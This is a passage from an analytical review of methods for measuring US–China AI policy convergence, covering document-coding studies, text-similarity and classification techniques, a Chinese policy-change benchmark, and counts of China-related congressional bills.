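Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of the two countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They analysed 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages, looking for topics on which the two might cooperate.

The researchers collected the documents in April 2024. They took government texts from a policy database and a report on AI safety in China, and added papers from leading AI companies. They focused on documents from 2023 or later but went back to 2021 where material was scarce. They left out state and provincial policies, international declarations, court decisions and think-tank reports, but made an exception for two widely discussed proposals for a Chinese AI law.

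The researchers coded passages with an adapted version of AGORA's categories and then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic. "Strong" meant most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding an issue the same way. "Moderate" meant some overlap with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two researchers graded each topic independently and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, but they did not calculate kappa or any similar measure of agreement.

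| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

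These grades describe overlap between the two countries' AI sectors more than between their governments. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85 per cent), many of them from Biden's 2023 order. Party and state bodies supplied only 82 of the 241 Chinese passages (34 per cent), while Chinese companies supplied 115.

Two of the four strong grades depend on mixing government documents with documents from companies and scholars. For using AI to improve safety, the American evidence comes from Biden's order, while the Chinese evidence comes from company papers by Tencent and Zhipu, along with a testing standard from a state-linked institute. For bringing stakeholders together, the explicit Chinese calls appear in scholars' draft laws, not in regulations. An analyst interested in government policy should grade the topics again without the company and scholar documents.

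A moderate grade can also hide large differences. Biden's order addressed the extra help that AI might give someone trying to build a chemical or biological weapon. The Chinese institute's safety benchmark lists hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, in the same group as gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss these chemicals, which would be little evidence of whether it could help build a weapon.

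Siddiqui and colleagues call these overlaps "areas of convergence", and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites their study as research on convergences between Chinese and Western approaches. But the grades combine documents from several years into one result, so they don't show whether the two countries' policies moved closer together. If both governments already wanted reliable AI in 2021 and still wanted it in 2024, their policies overlapped strongly on reliability without converging.

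Siddiqui and colleagues see the content of evaluations becoming more alike. Part of their evidence is that a Chinese standard for generative AI mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, though they report that a later draft dropped the mention.

To test for convergence, researchers could apply the same grades to similar sets of documents from 2023 and 2026. The study graded 14 of the 20 topics in the table as strong or moderate. If that count rose from, for example, 11 in 2023 to 16 in 2026, overlap would have increased. The American result would probably change a great deal, because Trump revoked the order the study relied on most.

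### Codes that nearly every strategy shares

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) tried to track convergence over time. They searched for strategies worldwide and coded 74 national ones published between 2017 and 2025, marking each code as present or absent. They saved the exact text behind each decision, which makes their work easier to check, but they don't report a figure for agreement between coders.

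Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research, 68 endorse ethical AI use and 23 name human rights as a goal. Faveri and Bhasin describe the first two results as strong convergence and the third as divergence.

A code that almost every strategy contains says little about any particular pair of countries. If k of n strategies contain a code, the chance that two strategies drawn at random agree on it is:

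[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

The first term covers pairs in which both strategies have the code, and the second covers pairs in which neither does. For research support, k is 71 and n is 74, so the chance is (71 × 70 + 3 × 2) / (74 × 73), or 92 per cent.

| Code | Strategies with the code | Chance that two random strategies agree |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 | 92% |
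| Ethical AI use | 68 | 85% |
| Become an AI leader | 59 | 67% |
| Name human rights as a goal | 23 | 57% |
| Ensure national security | 15 | 67% |

Almost any two strategies both support research, so it would not be very informative if the American and Chinese strategies did. It would be more informative if both named human rights, because only 9 per cent of random pairs do.

The table also shows that strategies can agree equally often on a common code and a rare one. Becoming an AI leader appears in 59 strategies and national security in 15, and random pairs of strategies agree 67 per cent of the time on each. Faveri and Bhasin treat the first as convergence and the second as divergence because they judge convergence by how common a code is. This can make countries appear to converge when they have become less alike. If a code spreads from 10 to 50 per cent of a large group of countries,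 agreement between random pairs falls from 82 to 50 per cent.

Code totals for each publication year also depend on how many strategies governments published that year. They published 18 of the strategies in 2019 and 5 in 2022, so the count for a code found in every strategy would fall from 18 to 5 even though its use had not changed. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the totals can mislead. They considered using percentages but rejected them because some years have so few strategies. In 2017 there were three, so one document could change a percentage by 33 points.

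Grouping the strategies into longer periods would give enough documents to compare percentages, with 35 from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from 2021 to 2025. But the countries in the two groups are mostly different, so a code might become more common because different governments published in the later period. Researchers can see a government change its own policy only if it published both an original strategy and an update.

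The study also excluded strategies that were not in English, but it probably covers China. The appendix lists China without the foreign-language label it gives to other countries, and Faveri and Bhasin name China, Canada and Finland as the publishers of strategies in 2017, which matches their count of three for that year. It is harder to tell which strategies were excluded, because the paper reports 11 exclusions while the appendix labels about 20 countries as having strategies in other languages.

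Even if the study includes China, its totals don't show which codes the Chinese and American strategies share, and China's 2017 strategy is too old to describe policy from 2023 to 2026. The totals are more useful as a benchmark. If researchers coded recent US and Chinese documents the same way, they could test whether the two countries had become more alike than random pairs of countries had over the same period.

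### The two action plans of July 2025

Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that the United States and China are converging on faster adoption of AI at home, promotion of AI exports and open-source models, and management of risks without constraining development. It compares earlier policy as well as the plans. Biden gave safety roughly the same status as economic opportunity, and Trump lowered it. In China, discussion of risks from frontier models slowly increased. The article concludes that safety is now a similar, secondary priority in both countries, but that the United States still has a much more developed approach to it.

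The plans are a good test of what coding can miss. The table compares them on six subjects.

| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan | Same position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source AI | Create a supportive environment for open models | Build cross-border open-source communities | Yes |
| Use by government | Give federal staff access to frontier language models | Make the public sector a leader in using AI | Yes |
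| Testing | Develop evaluations and testbeds | Build a system for testing and evaluating risks | Yes |
| Bias | Buy only models free from "ideological bias" | Eliminate discrimination and algorithmic bias | No |
| Climate change | Remove it from a federal framework on AI risks | Use AI to respond to it | No |
| International bodies | Counter Chinese influence in them | Make the United Nations the main channel | No |

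The two plans agree on all six subjects if we code only whether each subject appears, but on three if we code each government's position. The six subjects are examples, so these counts don't estimate how much the plans agree overall. But any study that codes for whether a subject appears, as Faveri and Bhasin do, can count opposite policies as a match.

The codebook should record whether a passage adds, keeps or removes a measure. This matters most for caution, because a code for "AI risk" would group a government that requires tests with one that wants to remove a risk from its guidelines.

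### Why expert readings conflict

Lin Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Just Security. They analysed 200 official documents from 2016 to July 2024, combining close reading with computer analysis of recurring terms. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) summarises their study as finding that the national governments are heading in opposite directions while local governments converge.

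The two analyses use different documents. Zhu and colleagues' set ends six months before Trump returned to office, so it misses the change in American policy most important to the Just Security analysis. Chinese policy also changed later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster in critical infrastructure.

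Zhu and colleagues focus on how each government steers AI, while Just Security mainly compares what the governments want to achieve. In Zhu and colleagues' account, Washington funds research, issues voluntary guidance and lets companies and universities lead, while Beijing sets a national plan and directs companies toward projects that fit it. Jernite and colleagues' survey also found that the two governments pursue similar goals by different means.

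"Heading in opposite directions" is also a stronger claim than the evidence in the summary supports. The summary describes two different national models, which could have been equally far apart in 2016 and 2024. At the local level, Zhu and colleagues compared leading regions such as California and Guangdong, and less developed ones such as Montana and Qinghai, and found that regions with similar resources had similar policies. This is strong evidence that the policies are similar, but the summary gives no earlier measurement to show that they became more similar.

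Studies that examine the same dimension can still reach different conclusions. Simmons (2025) also examined the role of the state in *China and the U.S. AI Race*, a Duke University honours thesis, and concluded that the United States was increasingly copying China's protectionist intervention. A student thesis deserves less weight than a journal article, but the US government bought a stake in Intel four months later, which is consistent with the argument. Zhu and colleagues looked at AI policy documents, while Simmons also used court cases, corporate reports and public debate. AI policy documents may contain little about trade barriers or government share purchases in chipmakers.

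Readings of foreign policy tend to find more divergence. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *How national narratives drive AI policy*, conclude that different national narratives lead to conflicting policies and obstruct international cooperation. *From innovation to deployment* treats China's July 2025 plan as a departure from the American approach because the plan presents AI as shared infrastructure. Just Security also notes this contrast in rhetoric but gives more weight to the similarities in policy.

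GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes agreement beginning to form on catastrophic risks. Its evidence includes the voluntary framework from Trump's June 2026 order, which would give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release, and a Chinese standards framework with a separate tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. Much of the remaining evidence comes from a Shanghai laboratory, a company in the United Arab Emirates and American state laws. These sources suggest wider concern about the same dangers, but they don't establish that the two national governments' policies have converged.

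*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) covers documents up to July 2026 and finds that both governments promote the spread of AI among preferred partners while restricting supplies to strategic competitors. A coder could mark this as a shared strategy or as growing rivalry. Both descriptions are accurate, and the governments may be using similar methods against each other, so any finding of "convergence" should specify the dimension being compared.

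The readings give stronger evidence that the two countries are converging on the goal of spreading AI through the economy than on how to govern it. The evidence on the goal includes a change in both countries' priorities. Claims of convergence on governance more often rely on a single date, mix companies with governments, or depend on general wording that both sides could accept.

### Matching documents across two systems

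American executive orders and Chinese State Council opinions both give instructions to other parts of the executive, so a researcher can reasonably use them to compare what each country's leaders want officials to do. They are a poor basis for comparing companies' duties, since neither usually binds companies directly.

A State Council opinion instructs provinces and cities, but a US president cannot direct state governments. China's AI Plus opinions may therefore include work on local services that a US executive order would leave to the states. If a coder finds more about local government in the Chinese text, the reason may be the president's limited authority rather than a lack of interest.

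The documents also vary in their level of detail. Biden's long list of tasks for federal bodies contains many separate passages to code. Siddiqui and colleagues took an average of 18 passages from each American executive document and 5 from each Chinese state document. A raw count would make the US government look much more active than China's. Using the share of passages in each document reduces the effect of length, but a general aim still isn't equivalent to an instruction with a named agency and a deadline.

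The two July 2025 plans are less comparable than an executive order and a State Council opinion. The American plan lists 90 near-term actions, according to a summary of the White House plan, and assigns most of them to federal agencies. The Chinese plan calls on "all parties" to act and assigns no tasks to specific ministries. Just Security recognises this difference and treats the Chinese plan mainly as a sign of broader policy direction.

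The AI Plus opinions would be a better counterpart to the domestic parts of the American plan. The State Council published them only five weeks after that plan, and they set out how Chinese officials should spread AI at home. The Chinese global plan should be compared with the third pillar of the American plan, on international diplomacy and security. These comparisons would probably show more similarity in domestic promotion and more disagreement about international institutions.

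Researchers cannot match comparable documents using database labels alone. AGORA labels the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a Chinese call for international cooperation, "enacted" and lists the private sector as its main addressee. It also labels the US Action Plan "enacted", but lists government as the main addressee. Another database, Digital Policy Alert, lists the Chinese plan of July 2025 as "under deliberation" in *Government announced Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A search for enacted policies could therefore include one Chinese diplomatic statement and miss a similar one.

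*Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a standard process for screening, annotating and validating documents. But a second editor has not yet reviewed the summaries of either the American plan or the 2023 Chinese initiative. Before using such annotations, a researcher should check who issued each document, whom it addresses, whether it binds them, and whether it concerns domestic or foreign policy.

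Researchers can then sort the documents into groups, such as binding rules, instructions to officials and diplomatic statements, and should compare documents over time within each group. China's diplomatic statements, for instance, now include the 2023 initiative, the July 2025 plan and the July 2026 plan on AI ethics described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Comparing these texts could show a change in China's diplomatic position. Differences between the 2023 initiative and the 2025 AI Plus opinions, however, could also arise because the initiative addresses foreign governments and the opinions instruct Chinese officials.

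## Measuring policy change in official texts by computer

Two coders can read a few dozen official documents, but researchers need software for larger collections. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), for example, draws on a collection of almost five million official Chinese documents. The main methods differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Method | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
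| Word and topic counts | A set of documents | How much of each document a word or topic makes up |
| Text similarity | Two texts | A score for how alike they are, or a list of matching passages |
| Judging policy change | An earlier and a later directive | A label, such as "broadens" or "reverses" |

### Word and topic counts

A raw word count mostly finds words that every document uses. A common correction, known as tf-idf, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others. In its simplest form, a word's weight is:

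share of the document's words × log(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

Suppose "technology" makes up 2 per cent of a plan and appears in 15 of 16 documents, while "testing" makes up 1 per cent and appears in only 2. "Testing" then has about 16 times the weight of "technology".

Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, listed the 20 words with the highest weights in each of 16 American documents and four national Chinese ones. They found the Chinese documents more consistent in focus, with seven words appearing in at least 75 per cent of them, while no word was that common in the American documents. But a word had to appear in only 3 Chinese documents to reach 75 per cent, compared with 12 American ones. A word with an even chance of appearing in any given document would reach that threshold 31 per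 cent of the time in the Chinese set and only 4 per cent of the time in the American set.

Hine and Floridi also used different software for each language, partly because written Chinese has no spaces between words. The weight of "innovation" in an American plan may therefore not be comparable with that of its Chinese equivalent, *chuangxin*, in a Chinese plan.

To study change over time, they compared an Obama-era research plan with two Trump-era documents that built on it, and found that "American" and "leadership" appeared more often in the later two. They did not repeat this for China because its ruling party had not changed, so their results cannot show whether the two countries' vocabularies were converging.

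Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together and estimate how much of each document belongs to each group. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, uses a topic model to sort 1,804 American bills into 12 topics. The researchers then grouped the topics by hand into seven themes. More than 500 bills concerned synthetic content and generative AI, and a similar number AI task forces.

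Topic-modelling software returns lists of words that people must interpret. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues obtained 227 topics from eight European Union documents, but about 14 per cent were too incoherent to interpret.

Even a coherent topic can combine acceleration with caution. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) gives topic shares for items in the American AI Action Plan. Of the ten topics, the same one has the largest share in both interpretability research (26 per cent), which counts as caution here, and enabling AI adoption (23 per cent), which counts as acceleration. Across all ten topics, the two items overlap by about 86 per cent. A topic model could therefore show US and Chinese documents becoming more alike while one government funded safety research and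 the other promoted adoption.

### Similarity and copied wording

Text comparison works well for finding copies. Pham and colleagues compared the 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that companies or advocacy groups offer to legislators. The software split each text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. It then scored each pair of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. The researchers called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80 per cent or more in the bill.

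| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday, a human resources company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 per cent, were highly similar to one of the models. The method also shows which parts of a model a bill leaves out. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but omits its section on data security.

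The number of matching bills depends on the threshold. Journalists had earlier linked six state bills to the Workday model. Pham and colleagues' threshold excluded one of these, a Connecticut bill, and added one from Oklahoma. Matching text doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, yet four bills from that year match it. Their sponsors may have amended them after the model was published, or the committee may have borrowed from existing bills.

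In Chinese policy texts, the main difficulty is separating copied policy from standard official phrasing. Hine and Floridi searched local AI plans for passages resembling a 2017 national action plan and found 544 matches, 126 of which were just the phrase "by 2020". Many of the remaining 418 were headings or ideological statements. Others were whole passages, such as one on healthcare research that appears in the plans of both Shenzhen and Nansha.

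Requiring longer matches removes much of this boilerplate. Memon and colleagues counted the 5-, 8- and 10-word sequences that school guidance documents from American states shared. Longer sequences rarely match by chance, but searching for them misses text that was copied and then edited.

A small edit can also reverse the meaning of a rule. Deleting one word and inserting two changes "Developers must report safety tests to the government before release" to "Developers need not report safety tests to the government before release". Dividing those three edits by the 21 words in the two sentences and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 86 per cent, although the edits remove the duty to report.

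Researchers can use embeddings to compare texts that use different words, including texts in different languages. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. But two texts on the same subject can score as similar even if they take opposite positions. When Chang and colleagues used embedding similarity to label policy changes, the labels agreed with experts' labels only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.09).

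### Judging what a later directive does

Chang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of Chinese government directives, mostly single paragraphs from longer documents. For each pair, an expert decided whether both directives concerned the same policy and, if so, how the later one affected the earlier one.

| Label | What the later directive does | Pairs | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
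| Consistency | Continues the policy | 255 | A city issues the same insurance notice for a new year |
| Expansion | Adds coverage, resources or obligations, or makes requirements stricter | 171 | A ministry adds staffing standards to a rural water programme |
| Restriction | Reduces coverage, relaxes obligations or makes requirements less strict | 176 | A province removes named steel firms from an electricity pricing policy |
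| Reversal | Repeals the policy or materially reverses it | 127 | A city repeals its opinions on helping companies list their shares |
| Irrelevant | Concerns a different policy | 271 | Two cities regulate their own gas supplies |

Asking coders about the subject first keeps them from dismissing difficult pairs too quickly. For example, China introduced its zero-COVID restrictions as epidemic control but lifted them in the language of economic growth. A coder choosing from all five labels at once might see the different vocabulary and mark the pair irrelevant.

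The label counts do not show how often Chinese policy changes. The first 300 pairs included 155 continuations and no reversals, so the researchers searched for pairs likely to have the rare labels, for example by looking for repeal language.

To test reliability, two experts independently labelled the same 119 pairs of directives. They agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether the two directives concerned the same policy, with a kappa of 0.730. Kappa fell to 0.527 on the full set of five labels. Reversals were the easiest change to recognise because they often name the document they repeal.

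Degrees of change were much harder to judge. Both experts chose consistency, expansion or restriction in 20 cases, but they chose the same label in only 7. Two people picking evenly at random among three labels would agree in about 6 or 7 of them. The sample is small, but it gives no evidence that experts can reliably tell a mild expansion from a continuation or a restriction.

Without special training, four flagship models from late 2024 and 2025 agreed poorly with the benchmark labels, with kappas of 0.256 for GPT-5, 0.265 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.273 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.282 for DeepSeek-V3. Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

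Chang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the expert labels. They tested it only on pairs whose source documents were not in the training data. Its kappa rose from 0.202 before training to 0.315 after training on 50 pairs, 0.460 after 400 and 0.524 after about 800.

The trained model's 0.524 is its agreement with the benchmark's labels, whereas the experts' nearly identical 0.527 is their agreement with each other. The original labels also used a looser rule for whether two directives concerned the same policy. When one coder relabelled 117 pairs under the stricter final rule, the trained model's kappa against the new labels was 0.11, below GPT-5's 0.26. These pairs were unusually difficult and only one person relabelled them, so the result is weak evidence about which model is better, but it does suggest that the trained model learned the looser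 rule.

### Results for Chinese AI policy

Chang and colleagues applied the trained model to pairs of AI directives from China's national, ministerial and provincial governments. The data begin in 1980, but the first pairs date from Jiang Zemin's leadership.

| Period | Pairs | Irrelevant | Consistency | Expansion | Restriction | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin, 1993–2002 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
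| Hu Jintao, 2003–2012 | 716 | 542 | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 |
| Xi Jinping, 2013–2024 | 65,311 | 60,951 | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 |

Under Xi, the model found about 13 expansions for every restriction, compared with fewer than 4 under Hu. But it counted pairs of directives, and one new directive can be paired with several earlier ones, so 1,147 expansions does not mean 1,147 changes of policy. Only about a quarter of the expansions came from national and ministerial documents. A comparison with the US federal government should use that quarter, not the provincial pairs.

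Because the model labelled most pairs irrelevant, even a low error rate could distort the totals. Mislabelling 1 per cent of truly irrelevant pairs as expansions would account for about 600 of the 1,147. The researchers checked ten high-confidence findings of change in a separate set of newly collected government documents. Eight were clearly correct, but ten cases are too few to estimate the error rate for AI policy.

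The totals also depend on how the software selects pairs to compare. In a test on general policy documents, Chang and colleagues used two embedding models, each of which selected 1,200 pairs. Only 16 pairs appeared in both sets. The classifier labelled 34 per cent of the pairs in one set as related and 53 per cent in the other.

The data end in 2024, so they cover only half of the years from 2023 to 2026. They leave out China's 2025 labelling rules and AI Plus opinions, and the whole period since Trump returned to office.

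### Separating acceleration from caution

Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not tightened steadily, contrary to what Western media often suggest. But their definition of expansion includes more obligations and stricter requirements as well as more resources. The 1,147 expansions could therefore be mostly subsidies, mostly new duties on AI companies, or a mixture. The label doesn't show whether a change favors acceleration or caution, which is the most important information for judging whether US and Chinese policy is converging on either.

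A second label could record whether the policy promotes AI or limits its risks. The table applies both labels to two invented directives.

| Later directive | First label | Second label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises a fund for AI computing from 100 million to 200 million yuan | Expansion | Promotes AI | More acceleration |
| Extends safety tests from chatbots to all generative AI services | Expansion | Limits risks | More caution |

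The second label would also make restrictions easier to interpret. Halving the computing fund would mean less acceleration, and exempting small companies from the safety tests would mean less caution.

Coders should base the second label on a measure's effect on AI, since its form can mislead. For example, an order requiring every hospital to adopt AI promotes AI even though it is an obligation, and a grant for testing dangerous capabilities limits risks even though it is a resource.

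*CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) classifies paragraphs from Chinese central government documents by the signal they send to officials: prohibiting, ambiguous, flexible, authorising or pressuring. After three months of training, three coders reached a kappa of 0.86, so people can label Chinese policy language very consistently when the categories are clear. But "pressuring" would cover both an order to meet an AI investment target and an order to inspect AI companies, so that label doesn't separate acceleration from caution. Chang and colleagues also tried to predict the direction of policy change from these signals alone, and the result was near chance.

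A directive can also move in both directions at once, for example by raising the computing fund and relaxing the safety tests. Chang and colleagues' coders had to choose one label for each pair. Splitting such directives into clauses and labeling each clause would work better for AI policy.

### What a US–China version would need

Counting changes within each country would show whether both countries' policies were moving in the same direction, but not whether the gap between them had narrowed. Researchers would also need to compare American and Chinese directives with each other at several dates.

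*RegDivergence-101* (2026) labels pairs of American and European life sciences rules "agree", "diverge" or "silent", a design that could be adapted to AI policy. A rising share of "agree" labels between American and Chinese AI rules would be evidence of convergence, provided the researchers chose the topics in advance. The "silent" label would distinguish a missing rule from an opposing one.

American documents would be harder to assemble than Chinese ones. For *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 721 Chinese policies from a single State Council website. They found no equivalent site for the United States, so they collected 603 policies from the websites of 12 federal departments. The Federal Register publishes executive orders and agency rules, but researchers would have to look elsewhere for documents such as the AI Action Plan. For China, IGCC's *Introducing the China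 Policy Document Navigator* describes a growing database of more than 46,000 documents on science, technology and innovation. Comparing all of them with a few hundred American texts would create many more chances to detect a change in Chinese policy than in American policy. The two sets should therefore cover the same dates, levels of government and types of document.

Researchers would then have to match each new directive with the right earlier one. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) tested software on 4,772 pairs of EU provisions. Large language models classified changes well when given the matching provisions. When the software also had to find the matches, embedding models specialised in law were the most reliable.

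The model in the Chinese study was given only the first 1,500 characters of each directive, which included the repeal language in 99 per cent of reversals. That limit could cause problems with American repeals. Trump's January 2025 order contains a long list of revocations, and a model given only the opening would detect that the order repealed something but could miss that Biden's AI order was on the list.

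Experts would need to label pairs in both languages, and the researchers should report accuracy separately for each country, because unequal accuracy would create a false difference between the governments. If each government had made 100 expansions and a model found 80 of the American ones but only 60 of the Chinese ones, the United States would appear to have expanded its policies more. Bao and colleagues asked 11 models questions about policy in both countries, and 10 did better on the American questions, though those questions may have been easier.

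Translating every text into English would not remove the language problem. Kimura-Ida (2026), in *Cross-lingual Comparison of Research Funding Projects with Multilingual Sentence-BERT*, compared 1,000 descriptions of Japanese research projects with their machine translations. The embedding model placed each description fairly close to its translation, but when Kimura-Ida used each version to find the ten most similar projects written in English, the two lists shared only 2.9 projects on average. Chinese policy texts might give a different result, so researchers should run the same test on them and check whether a directive keeps its label after translation. They should also use the same translation software for every year, because a change of software could look like a change in policy.

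Official style can also make texts similar. Governments use many of the same formal phrases whatever the subject, and a translator may make them more uniform. One check is to compare American directives on one subject with Chinese directives on an unrelated one, such as AI chips and forestry. Suppose the average similarity of AI directives rises from 0.70 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2026, while that of the unrelated pairs rises from 0.60 to 0.64. Style or translation would then account for 0.04 of the 0.05 increase, leaving 0.01 that might reflect AI policy.

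## Counting how often each government cites the other

Researchers can count how many passages in each government's official texts name the other country or its policy. These cross-references are a more direct clue than shared wording, which software can find but which seldom shows whether officials in one country had the other in mind.

They can divide the count by the number of documents or by the length of the text:

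references per 10,000 words = 10,000 × references / words

References per document and references per 10,000 words can rank countries differently. Suppose country A issues ten orders of 1,000 words, each with one reference to country B, while B issues a single 20,000-word plan with ten references to A. A averages 1 reference per document to B's 10, but 10 references per 10,000 words to B's 5.

Comparing citation rates requires a common unit of length, because Chinese text is usually measured in characters and English text in words. If a Chinese plan has 15,000 characters and its English translation has 10,000 words, ten references come to 6.7 per 10,000 characters but 10 per 10,000 words. Counting sentences in both languages is one way to avoid this problem. Each government's references to the other should also be reported separately, since eight American references to China and none in return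 would average four, the same as four each way.

The choice of search terms can matter more than the formula. Zhang (2025), in *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, names 18 bills in discussing Congress's efforts to cut technological ties with China. Only two have "China" in the title. Including titles that mention the People's Liberation Army or the Chinese company DeepSeek raises the count to four, and including "foreign adversary" or "foreign adversarial" raises it to seven. Searching the bills' full texts would find more, but would require these other terms too.

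### What each reference is for

A total mixes hostile references with friendly ones, so coders should also record what each passage does with the other country.

| Function | What the passage presents |
|---|---|
| Rival to beat | A competitor that one's own country must overtake or stay ahead of |
| Model to copy | A policy or practice that officials should adopt |
| Warning to avoid | A policy or practice that officials should not follow |
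| Partner in talks | Dialogue, agreements or joint work with the other government |
| Target of a restriction | A ban or limit on the other country's companies, products or access |

There are many American examples of the first function. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* One example of a restriction is the defence authorisation act for 2026, which bars DeepSeek's application from the intelligence agencies' systems (Zhang 2026, *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*).

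A clear case of China as a model is harder to find. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came close in September 2025 when he argued for quicker permits by contrasting how fast the two countries had built high-speed rail. But he added, "We don't want to just do what China does", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. The passage treats China mainly as a rival and slightly as a model, so coders should be able to give it a main and a secondary label.

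China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Most readers would take this as a warning about American conduct, although the text names no country. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In its account of the talks, China names the United States as a partner and also objects to American restrictions on Chinese AI. None of the five functions quite covers a complaint about restrictions the other side imposed.

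A neutral request for information does not fit either. In spring 2026 a House committee drafted a spending bill that would direct the State Department to compare American and Chinese approaches to AI safety, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). Both cases belong in an "other" category, which coders should inspect rather than leave out of the total.

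The same official can also refer to China both as a rival and as a negotiating partner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China a distant second in AI and said the United States wanted to keep its lead. In 2026 he was also expected to lead any formal US–China talks on AI, according to press reports cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A rise in references could therefore accompany either worse or better relations.

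### Counts of China bills in Congress

Most published counts cover all bills about China, whatever their subject. *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China* (Zhang and Wang, 2023) reports 2,229 results from a search of Congress's official website for "China" and "Chinese". Zhang and Wang removed 477 amendments and 248 bills that did not concern Chinese affairs, such as those on Chinese American culture. Among the remaining 1,504, the number per Congress rose from 166 in 2017–2018 to 480 in 2019–2020 and 858 in 2021–2022.

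*All Bark and No Bite?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts at least 576 China-related bills by mid-2024 in the Congress that began in January 2023. CSIS reports this as a continued increase, because its own figures for earlier Congresses are lower. It combined the official website with a business group's tracker and applied its own test of what was China-related, so its series cannot be joined to Zhang and Wang's. Putting its 576 after their 858 would show a fall of a third. The break between the two series comes at the start of 2023, where a study of 2023 to 2026 would begin.

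*The 119th Congress and China* (2025), by the consultancy The Asia Group, counts over 800 China-related resolutions, bills and amendments debated in 2024. It also reports nearly 40 hearings focused on China that year, down from 50 in 2023. Zhang and Wang excluded amendments, so the total of over 800 cannot extend their series either.

Zhang's two briefs at least use similar methods for the two parts of 2025.

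| | January to early August 2025 | Rest of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All bills and resolutions introduced | 12,624 | 5,354 |
| Those referring to China | 564 | 365 |
| Share referring to China | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The number of China bills fell, but their share rose because other bills declined more. Congress introduced far fewer bills overall in the second period, which included a 43-day government shutdown. Analysts can use the number to measure how much Congress produced on China and the share to gauge its priorities.

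Even the share overstates serious attention to China. Zhang found that only 247 of the 564 items in the first period had substantive provisions on China, while the others mentioned it in passing. Counting only the substantive items cuts the share from 4.5 to 2 per cent.

Few of these bills become law. By CSIS's count, five of the China-related bills introduced from 2023 to mid-2024 had been signed into law. Yet the defence act for fiscal 2024 alone contained around 200 provisions related to China. Enacted provisions are therefore a better measure of policy output than acts, which make Congress look almost inactive, or bills, which make it look far busier than it was.

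### AI bills that mention China

None of these figures measures how often AI policy refers to China. The official index of the Congressional Record, GovInfo's *China, People’s Republic of*, lists a 2026 bill to rename the Congressional Budget Office the "China Budget Office". Zhang's 2025 total for the later months includes a bill on the trade in donkey products. Such bills raise the count of references to China but have nothing to do with AI.

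There appears to be no published count of AI bills that mention China. The closest is Zhang's count of 30 substantive bills on cutting technological ties with China, introduced by August 2025, but these also cover routers, batteries, drones and cars. Democrats sponsored 12 of the 30 (40%), compared with 48 of the 247 substantive China bills (19%).

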